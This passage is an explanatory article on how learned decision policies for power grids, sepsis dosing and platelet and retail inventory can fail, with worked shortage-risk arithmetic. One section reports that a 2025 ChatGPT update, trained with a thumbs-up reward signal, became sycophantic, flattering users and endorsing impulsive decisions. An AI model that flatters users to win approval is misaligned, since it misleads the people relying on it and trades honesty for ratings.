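A policy controls a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps, making more than 8,000 decisions. In some tasks it can change how lines and generators connect at substations, and in others how much power the generators produce. Lines go out of service for maintenance, and in many tasks they also fail at random. A run ends early if the grid collapses, which happens when supply no longer meets total demand or when part of the grid becomes disconnected. The main measure of success is how long the policy keeps the grid running.

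The reward has three parts: a fixed amount for each step the grid survives, an amount that depends on how heavily the lines are loaded, and a deduction for costs. A collapse halfway through the month forfeits about half of the survival reward, while one on the last day forfeits only about a thirtieth, regardless of the size of the blackout. The survival reward therefore encourages a policy to avoid an early collapse, but not to limit the size of a blackout. Gross's platelet model, by contrast, penalises every unit of shortage and then continues to the next day.

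Marchesini and colleagues also include versions of the tasks with safety limits. Some limits apply at every moment, which is how grid operators usually think about safety. Others cap the total over a period, which is often easier to train for but allows individual violations. A blood bank that allowed three shortage days in 100 would be using the second kind, and the three days could be consecutive.

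All the learning methods in the study did much better with two simple rules taken from human operators: reconnect lines when possible, and do nothing when the grid is running normally. This suggests that the policies had trouble learning what operators treat as routine. The researchers blame the poor performance on the general difficulty of grid control, including its complicated physics, its randomness and the long delay before some decisions have an effect. These reasons are plausible, but they do not explain any particular collapse. The policies have run only in simulation, and the researchers say simulators need to become more realistic before anyone can use such policies on a real grid.

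### Sepsis treatment

The medical equivalent of a shortage is under-treatment. The best-known learned treatment policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers trained and tested it on past hospital records, so it did not treat anyone in the study.

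On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. But doctors choose doses partly according to how ill a patient is, so this comparison can make a bad policy look good.

Suppose that 100 mildly ill patients receive a low dose and 10 die, while 100 severely ill patients receive a high dose and 30 die. If 50 of the severely ill patients would have died on the low dose, the high dose saved 20 lives. But the recorded death rate is 10% for the low dose and 30% for the high dose, so a policy that could not tell the two groups apart would learn to give everyone the low dose.

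The AI Clinician uses many measurements of each patient's condition, which reduces this problem, but records rarely contain everything a doctor notices at the bedside. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined its recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment. Past records alone cannot settle this, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patients on different doses.

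Gross mentions that researchers have already formally verified learned policies for clinical treatment. Verification could show how often a policy would withhold a drug in a model of the disease. But if the model came from the same records as the policy, it could contain the same error about which doses save lives.

### A chatbot update

The clearest failure in live service comes from a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an early assessment published on 2 May, the company said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought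 that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

### Which policies were in service, and which causes are known

| Case | In service? | Evidence of the failure | Cause |
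|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | No, trained networks tested offline | Counterexamples and a proof | Partly established: irrelevant inputs can change decisions |
| Pensieve | No, trained networks tested offline | Counterexamples | Inferred: a high penalty for stalls |
| Aurora | No, retrained network tested offline | Counterexamples | Unknown, though large swings in lost data may be a trigger |
| Grid policies | No, simulation only | Simulated collapses | General difficulties, with no cause for a particular collapse |
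| AI Clinician | No, past records only | Disputed recommendations | Possible: records that leave out how ill patients were |
| ChatGPT update | Yes | Behaviour in use | Inferred by the company: a new reward signal |

Only the ChatGPT update affected people in ordinary use. There may be no other such cases partly because few organisations let learned policies make important decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write that the lack of firm guarantees about how these policies behave still limits their use where the stakes are high. The small number of recorded accidents is therefore weak evidence that the policies are safe.

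The cause of DeepRM's failure is the best supported, because researchers could change only the irrelevant inputs and watch the decision change. Testing a suspected fault in the reward takes more work, because researchers have to change only that part of the reward, retrain the policy, preferably several times, and see whether the failure disappears. Nobody has done this for Pensieve, so the stall penalty is still a good guess at the cause of its failure.

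## Why minimising cost leaves shortages around closed days

Measuring the effect of Pensieve's stall penalty would require retraining, but simple arithmetic can show much about the platelet model. A blood bank that minimises the combined cost of shortages and waste will accept some risk of running short, mostly on weekends and holidays. Better training would not remove this risk, because the lowest-cost solution includes it.

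### From a penalty to a risk

The simplest case is a newspaper seller who stocks up every morning and throws away the unsold copies at night. Let *b* be the cost of each copy the seller is short, *h* the cost of each unsold copy, and *F*(*q*) the probability that demand is at most *q* copies.

Suppose the seller has *q* copies and considers taking one more. With probability 1 − *F*(*q*), demand exceeds *q* and the extra copy saves *b*. Otherwise nobody buys it and it costs *h*. On average, the extra copy pays for itself if

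$$b\,(1-F(q)) > h\,F(q)$$

The seller should keep adding copies until this stops being true, which happens at the smallest *q* for which

$$F(q)\ge\frac{b}{b+h}$$

*F*(*q*) is also the chance of a day without a shortage. If a missing copy costs five times as much as a surplus one, the fraction on the right is 5/6, so the seller accepts a shortage on up to one day in six. A manager who sets a five-to-one ratio may never have considered whether shortages that often are acceptable.

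A policy can therefore achieve close to the lowest possible cost and still run short regularly. In the simulated platelet problem that Farrington and colleagues used, the PPO policy's cost was within 0.3% of the minimum, but it had shortages on about 3% of days.

### An ordinary weekend

In Gross's model, the stock on Saturday morning, which includes Friday's order, has to last until Tuesday's delivery. Average demand over that time is 1.75 units on Saturday, 3.25 on Sunday and 6.5 on Monday, or 11.5 in total. The sum of independent Poisson demands also has a Poisson distribution, which gives these chances of running short before Tuesday's delivery:

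| Units on Saturday morning | Chance of running short | Cost ratio *b*:*h* at which the rule picks this stock |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37% | About 1.1 to 1.7 |
| 15 | 12% | About 4.4 to 7.2 |
| 17 | 4.6% | About 12 to 21 |
| 20 | 0.75% | About 69 to 132 |

Twelve units slightly exceed average demand but run out early on more than one weekend in three. Fifteen units fall short on about six weekends a year, and twenty on about one weekend in 133.

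If the penalty for a missing unit is five times the penalty for a surplus one, the newspaper seller's rule gives 15 units. The bank has an 18% chance of needing the fifteenth unit, so on average that unit saves 0.92 penalty points and adds 0.82. The sixteenth saves 0.61 and adds 0.88. The rule would give 20 units only if the penalty for a missing unit were about 70 times the penalty for a surplus one.

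### Leftover platelets still have value

Unlike a newspaper seller, the blood bank can use Monday's leftovers on Tuesday. Gross's model charges for expired units but not for holding stock, so a surplus unit adds a cost only if it expires. The cheapest policy therefore orders more than the rule gives.

A unit that arrives fresh on Saturday keeps until Wednesday night. The bank should add another unit if five times the chance of needing it before Tuesday exceeds the chance that it will expire. If all the stock on Saturday is fresh, the sixteenth unit has a 12% chance of preventing a shortage and a 3% chance of expiring, so it is well worth adding. By this rough calculation, the bank should stop at 19 units, which reduces the risk of a shortage to 1.4%.

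But the bank cannot choose Saturday's stock directly. It places Friday's order before anyone knows Friday's demand, so a busy Friday leaves less for the weekend. On Friday morning it can choose only the total of stock and order, which has to last four days, over which demand averages 18 units in total. The same comparison gives a total of about 26. That leaves an average of 19.5 units for Saturday, but the chance of running short is 2.8%, twice as high as when the bank could be sure of having 19.

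This figure happens to be close to the 2.9% that Gross computed for an empty shelf, but it applies to each weekend. Over the 14 weekends in Gross's 100 days, it gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one shortage. This estimate is for a policy that minimises cost, and the trained network may order more or less.

A bank that aimed only to avoid shortages would fill the store every Friday. The model limits stock plus order to 30 units, and demand from Friday to Monday exceeds 30 about once in 300 weekends. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one shortage is therefore at least 4.6% under any ordering policy. Only more storage, weekend deliveries or an outside supply could lower that minimum.

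### The same pattern in a Dutch blood bank

Under the rule that van Dijk and colleagues tuned for the blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, the shortage risk is uneven across the week. Each weekday, the bank tops up its stock to a target, counted before that day's demand. The last column below assumes Poisson demand for single pools and ignores expiry, which would make the risks somewhat higher.

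| Order day | Target (pools) | Must last through | Average demand until then | Chance of running short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 65 | Tuesday | 47 | 0.5% |
| Tuesday | 74 | Wednesday | 53 | 0.3% |
| Wednesday | 80 | Thursday | 53 | Under 0.1% |
| Thursday | 64 | Friday | 47 | 0.7% |
| Friday | 82 | Monday | 70 | 7% |

Friday has the highest target but the smallest margin over average demand, and about ten times the shortage risk of any other day. Using a simple rule does not explain this. Haijema and colleagues computed the exact cheapest policy in batches of four pools, and it brought stock plus order to 20 batches (80 pools) on 97% of simulated Fridays.

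The risk is higher than in Gross's version, even though demand for single pools is steadier than demand in blocks of four. This is probably because patients who should get young platelets receive the freshest in stock in the Dutch model, so from Tuesday they mostly use the new deliveries. The weekend's leftover pools go mainly to the other patients, who need only about 12 on Tuesday and Wednesday together, so the remaining pools expire. Repeating the comparison with only those 12 pools gives a Friday target of 81, one below the published 82.

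So the five-to-one ratio does not correspond to any fixed level of safety. The risk that a bank accepts also depends on how likely its leftovers are to expire. Van Dijk and colleagues kept the ratio at five to one while shortening the shelf life in simulations of a second Dutch bank:

| Shelf life | Days with a shortage | Platelets wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| 5 days | 0.66% | 1.22% |
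| 4 days | 1.88% | 5.38% |

When shelf life fell by two days, shortage days rose from about one every two years to about seven a year, although the managers' stated priorities had not changed. If platelets never expired, holding a pool for three days would cost €0.30 in the north-eastern model, at €0.10 a day, against €750 for a missing pool. Stocking by the newspaper seller's rule would then leave a shortage on only one weekend in 2,500.

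### Holidays

A holiday next to a weekend lengthens the gap between deliveries. If the bank is also closed on Easter Monday, Saturday's stock has to last until Wednesday, and the average demand it must cover rises from 11.5 units to 16.5. Twenty units would then run short 16% of the time, instead of 0.75%. Keeping the risk below 1% would take 27 units. These figures assume normal weekday demand on the holiday, and the real risk is probably lower because hospitals schedule fewer operations on holidays.

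A policy trained in Gross's model would not adjust its orders for a holiday. The model has no holidays, and its state includes the day of the week but not the date, so nothing distinguishes the Friday before Easter from any other Friday. Even the day of the week may have had little influence, since Gross found that the trained policy relied mainly on the age of the stock. Somebody would have to override the order, or add the holiday calendar to the model and retrain the policy.

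Over longer breaks, the gap between deliveries can be as long as the platelets' shelf life. In 2025 the two Dutch Christmas holidays fell on a Thursday and a Friday. A bank closed on both days and over the weekend would have placed its last order on Wednesday, received it on Thursday and had no further delivery until Tuesday. Five-day platelets that arrived fresh on Thursday would have expired on Monday night.

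In this case leftover platelets can't be used later, so the one-in-six rule does apply. At normal weekday rates, average demand over the five days is 23 units. The rule gives a stock of 28 units, with a 13% chance of running short. Filling the store with 30 fresh units would still leave a 6% chance of a shortage and would waste about seven units on average, the donations of more than 140 people. Ordering earlier would not help, because platelets that arrived on Wednesday would expire on Sunday. A fifth closed day in a row would leave the bank with no usable platelets for a day.

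*Blood platelet production with breaks* is more reassuring about Easter and Christmas. It found that a simple top-up rule was still nearly optimal around such breaks and could keep both shortages and waste below 1%. If that means 1% of demand, a bank could still run short quite often. Suppose a bank with single-pool demand accepts a shortage in one five-day break out of six. On average, it would fall short by less than one pool per break, out of about 92 demanded, which is 0.9% of demand. The shortages would be small, but a manager who saw only the percentage might not expect them so often.

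Opening on one of the closed days may be better than stocking up. The second bank that van Dijk and colleagues studied could produce up to 20 pools on Saturdays.

### Can one number express a safety requirement?

A bank that finds these risks too high can raise the shortage penalty, but researchers disagree about whether penalties can express every safety requirement. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which Gross cites on this point, Vamplew and colleagues dispute the argument by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising a *scalar* reward, a single number for each step, is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. Silver and colleagues wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities", and they treated methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

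In the platelet model, Gross sets a penalty of five points per missing unit, so ten weekends that are each one unit short receive the same total penalty as one weekend that is ten units short. The single large shortage is probably much worse for patients, because a small shortage is easier to cover from another hospital. The penalty also does not depend on the order of shortages. A rule such as "never run short two days in a row" depends on what happened yesterday, which the model's state does not record.

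Both problems can be solved while keeping a single reward. Squaring the number of missing units before applying the penalty would penalise the one bad weekend ten times as heavily as the ten mild ones combined. Adding a yes-or-no entry for "short yesterday" to the state would let the reward penalise consecutive shortages, but would double the model to about 3.4 million states. Pitis, Bailey and Ba make a more general case for memory in a workshop paper cited by *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), arguing that rational agents with several objectives must allow for rewards that depend on more than the current state and action.

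A bank might want to avoid shortages first and consider waste only when choosing between equally safe policies. No ratio of shortage cost to waste cost exactly represents this strict priority. But the platelet model has a finite number of states and actions, so it has a finite number of memoryless policies that always place the same order in the same state. A large enough shortage penalty will make the safest of these the cheapest, however much it wastes. In practice, a very large penalty for a rare event makes the rewards noisy and can slow learning. It may also produce the kind of excessive caution that researchers suspect in Pensieve.

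A penalty for shortages cannot always match a limit on risk exactly, though the gap is small. Suppose the manager allows shortages on at most 4% of weekends and wants as little surplus as possible. Stocking 17 units on Saturday morning leads to a shortage on 4.6% of weekends, and stocking 18 leads to one on 2.6%. Any fixed penalty leads to one of these two levels, except at the exact value where both give the same expected reward. The way to meet the 4% limit with the least surplus is to stock 17 on about 70% of weekends and 18 on the rest, chosen at random. A separate constraint on shortages can specify that mixture, but a penalty cannot.

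The defenders of scalar reward seem to be right that it can express most of what a blood bank would want, but finding the right numbers is a more serious difficulty. At the second Dutch bank, managers were willing to accept three or four shortage days a year in return for fresher platelets. Van Dijk and colleagues could not enter that target directly, so they lowered the ratio of shortage cost to waste cost until the simulated policy ran short on about 1% of days. The average age of the platelets that patients received fell from 3.75 days to 3.18. They also warn that each additional cost makes it harder to choose numbers that have the intended effect.

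### What a constraint guarantees

A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the manager state the limit directly. It keeps the ordinary reward and adds a second quantity with a ceiling:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

For the blood bank, *r* could be the negative of waste, and *c* could be 1 on days with a shortage and 0 otherwise. The manager chooses the limit *d*. A common training method raises the penalty on *c* while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. This automates the search that van Dijk and colleagues did by hand.

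The 𝔼 in the constraint makes the limit apply to an average over many possible runs. Suppose each run lasts 100 days and *d* allows one shortage day per run, ignoring the discount. The limit then permits both a policy that runs short on one day in every run and a policy that has no shortages in nine runs out of ten but ten shortage days in a row in the tenth. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) object to constrained models for this reason in *SPoRt*, a paper on safety guarantees for learned policies. They point out that many applications need a bound on the probability that a single run breaks the safety rule.

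A strict enough limit on the average number of shortage days also limits the chance of having any shortage. That chance is never greater than the average, so a limit of 0.05 days per run would keep it to 5% or less. Discounting weakens this guarantee considerably, because a shortage on the last of Gross's 100 days keeps only about 13% of its weight. A discounted limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees only that the chance of a shortage is below about 37%. Both guarantees assume that the finished policy meets the constraint, which training a neural network does not ensure.

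A limit on average risk also does not stop shortages from clustering around holidays. Suppose a bank has 20 units every Saturday morning, with 45 ordinary weekends a year and seven that include a closed Monday. Its risk of a shortage is 0.75% on each ordinary weekend and 16% on each long one. The average is 2.8%, so the bank would satisfy a limit of 3% while running short on about one long weekend in six. A policy that minimises waste under such a limit would tend to produce this pattern, because preventing a shortage wastes the most units when the gap between deliveries is longest. A manager who wants holidays to be as safe as other weekends would need to set a separate limit for them.

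## Hidden demand, changed conditions and unstable training

Even a perfectly trained policy allows some shortages, because it is trained to balance them against waste. Imperfect learning can cause more. The data may understate demand, conditions may change after training, or training may produce a poor policy. Alibaba has used past data to measure how the third problem affects stockouts. The evidence for the other two is mostly theory, simulation and researchers' warnings.

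### Sales records hide unmet demand

A shopkeeper who stocks 17 newspapers and sells all 17 knows only that demand was at least 17. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. Recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock, so a company that treats sales as demand will underestimate demand whenever it has run short. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, say that treating sales as demand is common in retail forecasting, where sales reports often omit whether a product ran out.

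The error can also make itself worse. Suppose a newspaper seller retrains an ordering policy every week on the last six days of sales. At a cost ratio of five to one, the seller should cover demand on five days out of six, which means stocking the second-highest daily figure. Here are four weeks of invented numbers:

| Week | Stock each morning | Daily demand | Recorded sales | Stock for next week |
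|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9, 12, 14, 11, 17, 19 | 9, 12, 14, 11, 17, 19 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 10, 13, 20, 18, 12, 9 | 10, 13, 17, 17, 12, 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 17 | 8, 11, 14, 10, 13, 15 | 8, 11, 14, 10, 13, 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 12, 19, 10, 17, 18, 11 | 12, 14, 10, 14, 14, 11 | 14 |

Week 3 is quiet, so the policy cuts the stock to 14. Week 4 is the busiest of the four, with demand for 87 copies, but the seller records only 75 sales, fewer than in week 1. A policy trained on true demand would now stock 18, but the policy trained on sales stays at 14 because no recorded figure can be higher than that. Its stock cannot rise after a busy week, so the next quiet week will probably lower it again. Madeka and colleagues mention this kind of decline, which is known as the "spiral down effect" in revenue management, the field that deals with problems such as how many cheap airline seats to sell.

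Keeping older records slows the decline, because they include days with more stock. If Alibaba keeps to its plan of retraining every month and a half on the latest 90 days, it will lose those records quickly, and each new policy will learn only from stock levels that the previous two policies set. Alibaba therefore needs some way to estimate the sales it missed.

Collecting more of the same records does not solve the problem. If a shop never stocks more than 15 units, its sales records cannot show whether demand on a sold-out day was 16 units or 60, however many such days they cover. Kumar and Mouchtaki examined the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method for censored records, and found that without any higher orders its performance stopped improving after a few dozen observations.

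A few deliberately large orders help much more, provided the method treats sold-out days correctly. Suppose a shop stocked 15 units on 45 days, and customers wanted more than that on 18 of them. On five other days it stocked plenty, and demand was 10, 12, 16, 18 and 21. If the shop treats sales as demand, 47 of its 50 records are 15 or lower, so the five-to-one rule still gives an order of 15 despite the extra orders. The Kaplan–Meier estimator accounts for demand exceeding 15 on 21 days (42%). Demand was fully recorded on only three of those days, so the estimator divides the 42% equally among the three recorded values, 16, 18 and 21, giving each a probability of 14%. Demand is then at most 16 with probability 72% and at most 18 with probability 86%, so the rule gives an order of 18.

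Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the extra cost of ordering from limited records rather than full knowledge of how demand varies, under the least favourable pattern of demand. Making one order in 50 deliberately high reduced this extra cost by about 23.5%, and making five in 50 high reduced it by about 61%. A blood bank that orders daily and makes five in 50 orders high would risk some waste on one day in ten.

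*In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) builds a similar correction into the training of a demand model. Training raises the probability that the model gives to demand equal to sales on days with stock left over, and to demand higher than the stock on sold-out days.

Online retailers can use other data to estimate missing demand. Alibaba estimates a day's missing demand from the time the product sold out. For example, if 60 units sold in the first 60% of the day, a simple projection gives 100 for the whole day. Amazon uses page views. Madeka and colleagues multiply the views of a sold-out product by the share of views that normally lead to a sale. If one view in 20 normally leads to a sale and the page gets 400 views after the product sells out, Amazon adds 20 units to the day's recorded sales.

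Alibaba's method has nothing to project from if the product was out of stock all day. Amazon's still works in that case, but it assumes that people who view a sold-out page would have bought at the usual rate, and some of those views may come from the same customer checking again. Xie and colleagues argue that the success of Alibaba's policy in use suggests the estimates were suitable. This is fairly weak evidence, because Alibaba cannot see unmet demand when the policy is in use either.

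Caution about the data can make shortages more likely. Researchers often train a policy that learns from fixed records to prefer decisions those records support well. Sales records are most informative about low demand, because even a small stock covers it, and least informative about high demand. Han, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*, show that this caution lowers the stock targets. The policy's cost still approaches the minimum if past stock was often high enough to reveal the demand that the best policy has to plan for. For a policy that keeps learning in service, they instead propose starting with high targets and lowering them as records accumulate. Early errors would then tend to produce surplus stock rather than shortages, which a blood bank would presumably prefer.

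Having a person check the orders may not help, because people make the same error. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes how staff may mistake sales for demand after a stockout, decide that the computer's proposed order is too large, and reduce it.

A blood bank can largely avoid hidden demand by recording every request, including the ones it could not meet. If it records only the platelets it issued, a hospital that asked for eight pools and received six will appear to have asked for six. Gross's platelet model starts from a known demand distribution, so hidden demand cannot affect its training. But somebody has to estimate that distribution for a real bank, and the estimate would be too low if the records left out unmet requests.

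### Late deliveries, failed supplies and rare events

Alibaba trains its policy on a model in which each product has a fixed delivery time. Real delivery times vary, and Xie and colleagues warn that such a policy may keep too little stock if the variation is large. They do not measure this effect, but the platelet model shows how it could arise.

A late Tuesday delivery has the same effect as a closed Monday, which raised the risk for a bank with 20 units on Saturday from 0.75% to 16%. If one Tuesday delivery in ten is a day late, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.75% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 2.3%, three times the risk with punctual deliveries. The average delivery time rises only from 1 day to 1.1 days, so a simulator that used the average would miss most of the risk.

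Amazon's simulator varies delivery times but assumes that suppliers always send everything Amazon ordered. Madeka and colleagues point out that this could make comparisons between policies misleading. A policy that always buys more might look wasteful in the simulator but do better in reality, because its extra stock would cover incomplete deliveries.

Incomplete deliveries became a serious problem for Alibaba during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Xie and colleagues, its earlier learned system was mainly a response to uncertainty about how much of each order would arrive. They give no figures for how a policy that did not account for this uncertainty would have performed.

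The right response depends on why deliveries are incomplete. If a supplier sends 60% of whatever a company orders, the company can order 100 units to get 60. If the supplier has only 60 units to sell, ordering more than 60 doesn't help, and the company needs a reserve or another supplier. A policy trained only on the first situation might respond to the second by placing ever larger orders. A blood bank is in the second situation when its donors stay at home, and its reserve will expire within days.

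Training also gives a policy little experience of rare events. If an event has probability *p* in each episode, and episodes are independent, the chance that it never happens in *N* episodes is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

Gross trained the platelet policy for 25,000 episodes, which gives these figures:

| Chance of the event in one episode | Average number of episodes with the event | Chance that training never includes it |
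|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 25,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 78% |

The policy probably learns very little from two or three encounters in 25,000 episodes. If the one-in-10,000 event carries a penalty of 100 points, it adds an average of 0.01 points per episode, whereas a single ordinary Monday in the earlier example had an expected penalty of 0.81. These figures apply only to events the simulator can produce. If nobody has programmed a transport strike into it, the policy will never encounter one in training, however long that lasts.

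Real data can be less varied than their volume suggests. For one of its tests, Alibaba trained policies on 50,000 product histories of 90 days each, or more than 12,000 years of daily records. But all the histories covered the same three months, July to September 2024. A port closure in that period would have appeared in thousands of histories but given the policies only one closure to learn from, and if no port closed, they learned nothing about how to handle a closure.

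Frequent retraining helps with lasting changes. Suppose demand doubles just after Alibaba has retrained its policy. At the next retraining, a month and a half later, half of the 90 days of data will reflect the new demand, and after three months all of them will. The policy can react sooner, because its inputs include recent sales and forecasts, but how well it reacts depends on what it learned from earlier changes. A 90-day window is too short to cover annual events. When the policy prepares for Christmas, its training data no longer include the previous Christmas, so it has to rely on its forecasts and on information about coming promotions.

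### Stock levels that training rarely visits

A policy trains mostly at the stock levels that its own orders usually produce. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) examined how policies behave outside that range. They trained policies at Amazon on 40,000 simulated products and compared the policies' orders with proven properties of the best possible policy. Two of these properties are that extra stock, whether on the shelf or on its way, should never increase the next order, and that one extra unit should reduce the order by no more than one.

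When deliveries took between two and seven periods, the learned policies earned up to 5.7% more than two standard ordering rules, but they violated the first property at some stock levels. For one product, Maggiar and colleagues plotted the order quantity against stock on the shelf and stock due in the next period. In parts of the plot, the order rose as stock rose. The stock combinations that came up when they tested the policy clustered in one region, and the researchers think a lack of training elsewhere partly explains the violations.

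A policy that orders more as stock rises also orders less as stock falls, which could turn low stock into a shortage. A good policy rarely lets stock run low, so its training may include few examples of recovering after an unexpected rush of demand. This is a plausible cause of shortages, but the failures that Maggiar and colleagues describe involved excess stock.

Those failures appeared in experiments with past sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The training data covered part of 2013, without Christmas, and the test data ran from 2014 to 2017, including the jump in demand after the earthquake of April 2016. The 200 policies each learned from a different random set of 1,000 products. The median policy had an average reward of 2,198, but the mean across the 200 was about −735,000 because a few policies did catastrophically badly. In one case, the policy's purchases after the earthquake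 pushed stock far above its usual range. The policy had learned nothing useful about such levels and kept buying, which pushed stock higher still.

Someone who trained only one of these policies would probably have got a good one, but might not have noticed a bad one until the earthquake. With 10,000 products in each training set, the mean rose to 2,232, close to the median of 2,240, which suggests that the worst failures had disappeared. A blood bank that trains on its own records has far less varied data.

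As a remedy, Maggiar and colleagues added a penalty to the reward whenever an order violated one of the known properties. On the simulated products, this changed the average reward by less than 0.3%. On the grocery data, it made very poor results rarer and prevented the runaway buying in the case they examined, which is good evidence that the strange orders caused that failure. However, the penalty applies only at stock levels that come up during training, so it does not guarantee sensible orders at other levels.

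### One method, many possible policies

Anyone who trains a policy must first choose *hyperparameters*, settings such as how far each update can change the network's weights. PPO has at least ten that may need adjusting, and so does *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), the method Alibaba uses. Even with identical settings, two runs can produce policies of different quality if they use different *random seeds*, numbers that determine the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights.

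*Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) cites earlier results by Gijsbrechts and colleagues on six fairly small ordering problems. The learned policies cost 3.0% to 6.7% more than the best possible ones. To get that close, the earlier researchers had to try 250 combinations of hyperparameters for each problem and keep the best run. A company that tried only a few would probably have done worse.

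Alvo and colleagues used a different training method on the same problems. In most ordering problems the rules governing stock levels are known, so a computer can replay a demand history and calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would have changed the total cost. General-purpose methods such as PPO have to estimate this by trying random variations. Alvo and colleagues tested twelve combinations of hyperparameters, and with each the cost was too close to the minimum for them to detect a difference. Amazon also uses their method.

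The direct method is less reliable when data are scarce. Xie and colleagues compared it with PPO on synthetic demand, using ten histories for training and ten more to decide when to stop training. In one set of problems, the direct method's policies cost 45% more than the best possible and PPO's cost 5% more. In another set, where each day's demand depended on the previous day's, the ranking reversed, with the direct method 7% above the minimum cost and PPO 19% above.

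### Alibaba's test on past data

Alibaba's comparison shows the effect on stockouts. The company trained policies on the 50,000 histories from summer 2024, validated them on another 5,000, and tested them on 5,000 histories from February to April 2025, without placing any real orders. It made ten attempts to find good hyperparameters for each version.

DDPG trains one network to estimate the future cost of each possible order and another to choose the order with the lowest estimate. If the estimates are poor, the second network learns to place bad orders. Alibaba tried it with and without two pieces of structure from inventory theory. The first is the stock target that its policy uses in service, written here as a formula:

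$$\text{order}=\max(\text{target}-\text{total stock},\,0)$$

Total stock again includes deliveries on their way. The second structure ties the network's output to demand. The network sets the weights on recent sales, longer-term sales and two forecasts. The weighted sum plus a constant is the target, or the order itself when Alibaba uses this structure alone.

The table compares each version with DDPG using both structures. Positive numbers are worse.

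| Training method | Structure | Stockout rate (percentage points) | Turnover time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | None | +10.10 | +6.13 |
| DDPG | Target minus total stock | +6.03 | +6.46 |
| DDPG | Tied to demand | +4.41 | −0.41 |
| DDPG | Both | 0 | 0 |
| Direct method | None | +2.10 | −1.25 |
| Direct method | Target minus total stock | +2.18 | −2.81 |
| Direct method | Both | +1.91 | +0.23 |

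Without either structure, DDPG's stockout rate was 10.10 percentage points higher, or about 37 more days out of stock per year for an average product. DDPG also held more stock relative to sales, so leaner inventory does not explain the additional stockouts. The target formula alone removed about four of the ten points, but Alibaba needed both structures to remove them all.

The formula helps because it subtracts the stock from the target, so the network doesn't have to learn how the order should change with stock. In the earlier example, a target of 500 units and a total stock of 420 gave an order of 80. If the stock were 450, the order would fall to 50. A network that chooses the order directly has to learn this relationship from experience. The link to demand similarly helps with differences in scale, since one policy has to handle products that sell 10 units a week and products that sell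 10,000.

In their experiments with invented demand, Xie and colleagues also found that the formula kept stock within a narrower range, so training returned to the same situations more often and the cost estimates improved faster. This need not worsen the problem that Maggiar and colleagues found if the target stays steady. The policy has even less experience of unusual stock levels, but the subtraction still produces a sensible order there.

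Amazon chose not to use the target formula. Madeka and colleagues note that ordering up to a target is known to be suboptimal when unmet demand is lost and delivery times vary. It is not always optimal for platelets either, because their age also matters. Alibaba's version largely avoids this objection because the network can choose a different target for each situation.

The ten-point difference is good evidence that the way Alibaba trained the policy affected stockouts, because the method, the data and the number of attempts were the same. Its exact size is less certain, because Xie and colleagues give no margin of error and acknowledge that more attempts might have narrowed the gap. One attempt took about 24 hours, so ten attempts was a realistic number for the company. The test also had the other problems discussed above, since it used fixed delivery times and estimated demand for sold-out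 days. Without any structure, the direct method came within about two points of the best result, so the large gap is partly due to a weakness of DDPG.

### Is a simpler simulator safer?

A more realistic simulator could account for hidden demand and late deliveries, but it would also give the policy more situations to learn and can make training less reliable. Xie and colleagues say that in their experience, better training on a simple model outweighs the benefits of a more complex one. Their own policy was trained with fixed delivery times, and Amazon's policy was trained without incomplete deliveries. Both still reduced stock when deployed, with no clear sign of more shortages.

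So an unrealistic simulator need not cause shortages. But neither company has published a comparison between a policy trained on a simple model and one trained on a more realistic model of the same warehouse. Until someone does, the warning about variable deliveries and the defence of simple models are both reasonable opinions. An organisation can train a policy on a simple model, then test it on a harsher one with late deliveries and sudden jumps in demand before using it to place real orders.

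Unstable training should be easier to detect in a blood bank than at Alibaba. The simulated platelet problems used by Gross and by Farrington and colleagues are small enough for researchers to calculate the best possible policy. Comparing a trained policy with it would expose a costly failure in training, whatever the cause. Alibaba's policy uses 190 pieces of information about each product, too many for anyone to calculate the best possible orders.

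## Computing a trained policy's shortage risk by model checking

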